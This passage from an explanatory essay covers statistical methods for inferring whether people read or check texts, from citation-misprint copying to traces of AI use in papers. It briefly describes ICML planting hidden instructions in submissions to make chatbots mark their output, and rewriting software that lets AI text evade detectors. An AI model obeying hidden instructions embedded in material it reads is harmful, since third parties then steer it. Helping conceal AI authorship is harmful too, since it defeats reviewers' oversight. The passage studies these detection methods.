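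*D* = *N* × *M*

*T* = *N* × *M* / (*R* + *M* − *RM*)

Solving for *R* gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 22%

The earliest authors had few or no misprints to copy, and correcting for this reduces the estimate to 17%. Simkin and Roychowdhury settled on about 20%.

Unlike Crotty's count, this method doesn't require knowing the leak rate in advance. The number of different misprints shows how often authors make new ones, and the number of repeats shows how often others fail to correct them.

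In a follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, the two researchers studied twelve well-known physics papers. The simple ratio varied from 12% to 58%. They simulated the process, combined all twelve papers, and got a median estimate of 18%, with a 95% probability that the true value was below 34%. They concluded that authors copy about 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

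Critics replied that copying a citation doesn't prove that the author hasn't read the paper, since someone may read it carefully and later copy the details from a list. Simkin and Roychowdhury conceded that they could not rigorously rule this out but thought it more natural to assume that people who copy a citation have not read the paper. They also defined a reader as anyone who had consulted a trusted source for the citation, including a reputable database. This definition can cause the opposite error, by counting as a reader an author who copied the details from a database without reading the paper. The estimate is therefore good evidence about copying but much weaker evidence about reading.

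Another objection was that some misprints are more likely than others, so two authors might make the same one by chance. The first paper put the probability of an accidental repeat at one in 10,000 for a single wrong digit in a four-digit page number. That is far too low, since there are only 36 ways to get one digit wrong. But chance repeats don't explain the data. The follow-up calculates that a misprint with a probability of one in 50 should appear about four times among 196 misprints, whereas the most common one appeared 78 times.

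Some authors also repeated their own misprints in later papers. Allowing for this raises the simple estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%. Simkin and Roychowdhury also checked 88 of the misprinted citations against the original articles and found that 16 were correct there, so the citation database had introduced those errors. They couldn't tell how many real misprints the database had corrected.

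The later paper *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) adds that authors who copy citations produce more than their share of misprints, so the simple ratio underestimates the share of all citations that come from people who consulted the original. Highly cited papers may also be unrepresentative. Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest that about a third of authors consult the original when less famous papers are included, since those papers appear in fewer reference lists that can be copied.

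The method would be harder to use now because many authors get citation entries from websites rather than from other papers. In this model, the 16 conference papers that repeated a wrong title from OpenReview would look like cases of copying, although all their authors could have read the article. Chatbots may also give the same invented title to two authors who ask similar questions, so a repeated error would no longer show that one had copied from the other.

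### Biases in the counts

Several other problems affect counts of traces even when the calculation is sound. They distort different terms of the formula, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

False positives inflate the count. *Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing-education papers, began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated after manual checks. Without those checks, its total could have been about 15 times as high. Conservative checks can also discard references that were fabricated, so the confirmed number may be somewhat low.

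**Uneven search effort** makes some traces more likely to be found than others. If searchers examine every paper from one conference and a tenth of those from another, the first will seem to have ten times as many traces even if authors at both check equally well. Conferences that publish their papers openly are easier to search than journals that charge for access. Search effort also varies over time, since a burst of publicity can bring in many volunteers. Even a good database takes time to add new papers, so a search like Crotty's will miss some recent traces.

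**Silent removal** makes the count too low. If a journal deletes a phrase from a published paper before anyone outside records it, the paper looks the same as one that was successfully checked before publication, even though readers may have had the faulty version for months.

**Publication dates** can assign traces to the wrong year. Some dates are wrong, most obviously those of the 34 papers in Academ-AI that seem older than ChatGPT. Correct dates can also mislead, because a paper published in early 2024 may have been written in mid-2023, when fewer authors used AI. Dividing its traces by the AI share for 2024 would make the survival rate look too low.

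Newer models no longer produce some of the old phrases, and the resulting drop in the leak rate can hide a large change in checking. Suppose the leak rate for a phrase falls from 1% to 0.1%, while the share of these leaks that survive checking rises from 10% to 50%. The share of AI-assisted documents published with the phrase then halves, from 0.1% to 0.05%, even though the people who check are five times as likely to miss it.

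A growing count can be equally misleading. If authors use AI for three times as many papers and check each one exactly as before, the number of traces triples. To detect a change in checking, we would have to measure the AI share and leak rate for the same kind of text in both periods. For chatbot phrases, that would require saved drafts or experiments with the models authors used at the time, and some of those models are no longer available.

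### Missed flaws and clean texts

Even if we measured perfectly what people miss, we wouldn't know how many of them had read the text. The *BMJ* reviewers missed about 71% of the planted errors in the first paper, while someone who never opened it would have missed them all. By Bayes' rule, a single missed error multiplies the odds that a reviewer read nothing by only 1/0.71, or about 1.4. If we started with a 10% probability that a reviewer hadn't read the paper, one missed error would raise it to about 13.5%.

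Missing all nine errors is much stronger evidence. If a careful reader had the same independent chance of missing each one, the odds would rise by a factor of about 21, which would raise the probability from 10% to 70%. The real factor is probably lower, because a reader who lacks the expertise to spot one statistical flaw is likely to miss others. Greenhalgh's letter is also a reminder that a reviewer can notice an error and still leave it out of a report.

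People can also check and still miss a flaw because they do the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective with no obvious sign. The researchers recorded what the participants did and where they looked. Participants often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident. Some ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. If researchers had seen only the finished programs, they could not have distinguished these participants from people who accepted the agent's work without looking.

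An obvious flaw is more informative than a subtle one. Suppose people who read a paper's introduction overlook a chatbot's remark in its first sentence only 2% of the time. Finding the remark in print then raises the odds that a given person skipped the introduction by a factor of 50. That person may still have read the results and checked every number in them.

We learn even less from the absence of a trace. If the leak rate is 1% and nobody reads any of 1,000 AI-written drafts, 990 of them will still have no trace. A careful reader would have removed the traces from the other 10. A text without a trace is therefore almost as likely without checking as with it, so finding one should hardly change our opinion of whether anyone checked it.

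Conferences can deliberately raise the leak rate, which makes the absence of a trace more informative. ICML hid instructions in submissions to make chatbots mark their answers, and these worked on most chatbots over 80% of the time. The absence of a mark therefore lowers by a factor of about five the odds that a reviewer pasted in a chatbot's answer. But this holds only if the reviewer didn't know about the marks, and many could have known.

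Authors can also have software remove the signs of AI. In an experiment with abstracts, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that a detector missed 13.5% of the AI-written versions. After a program had rewritten them to sound more human, the detector missed 96.6%. An author can run such a program without reading the draft or the result.
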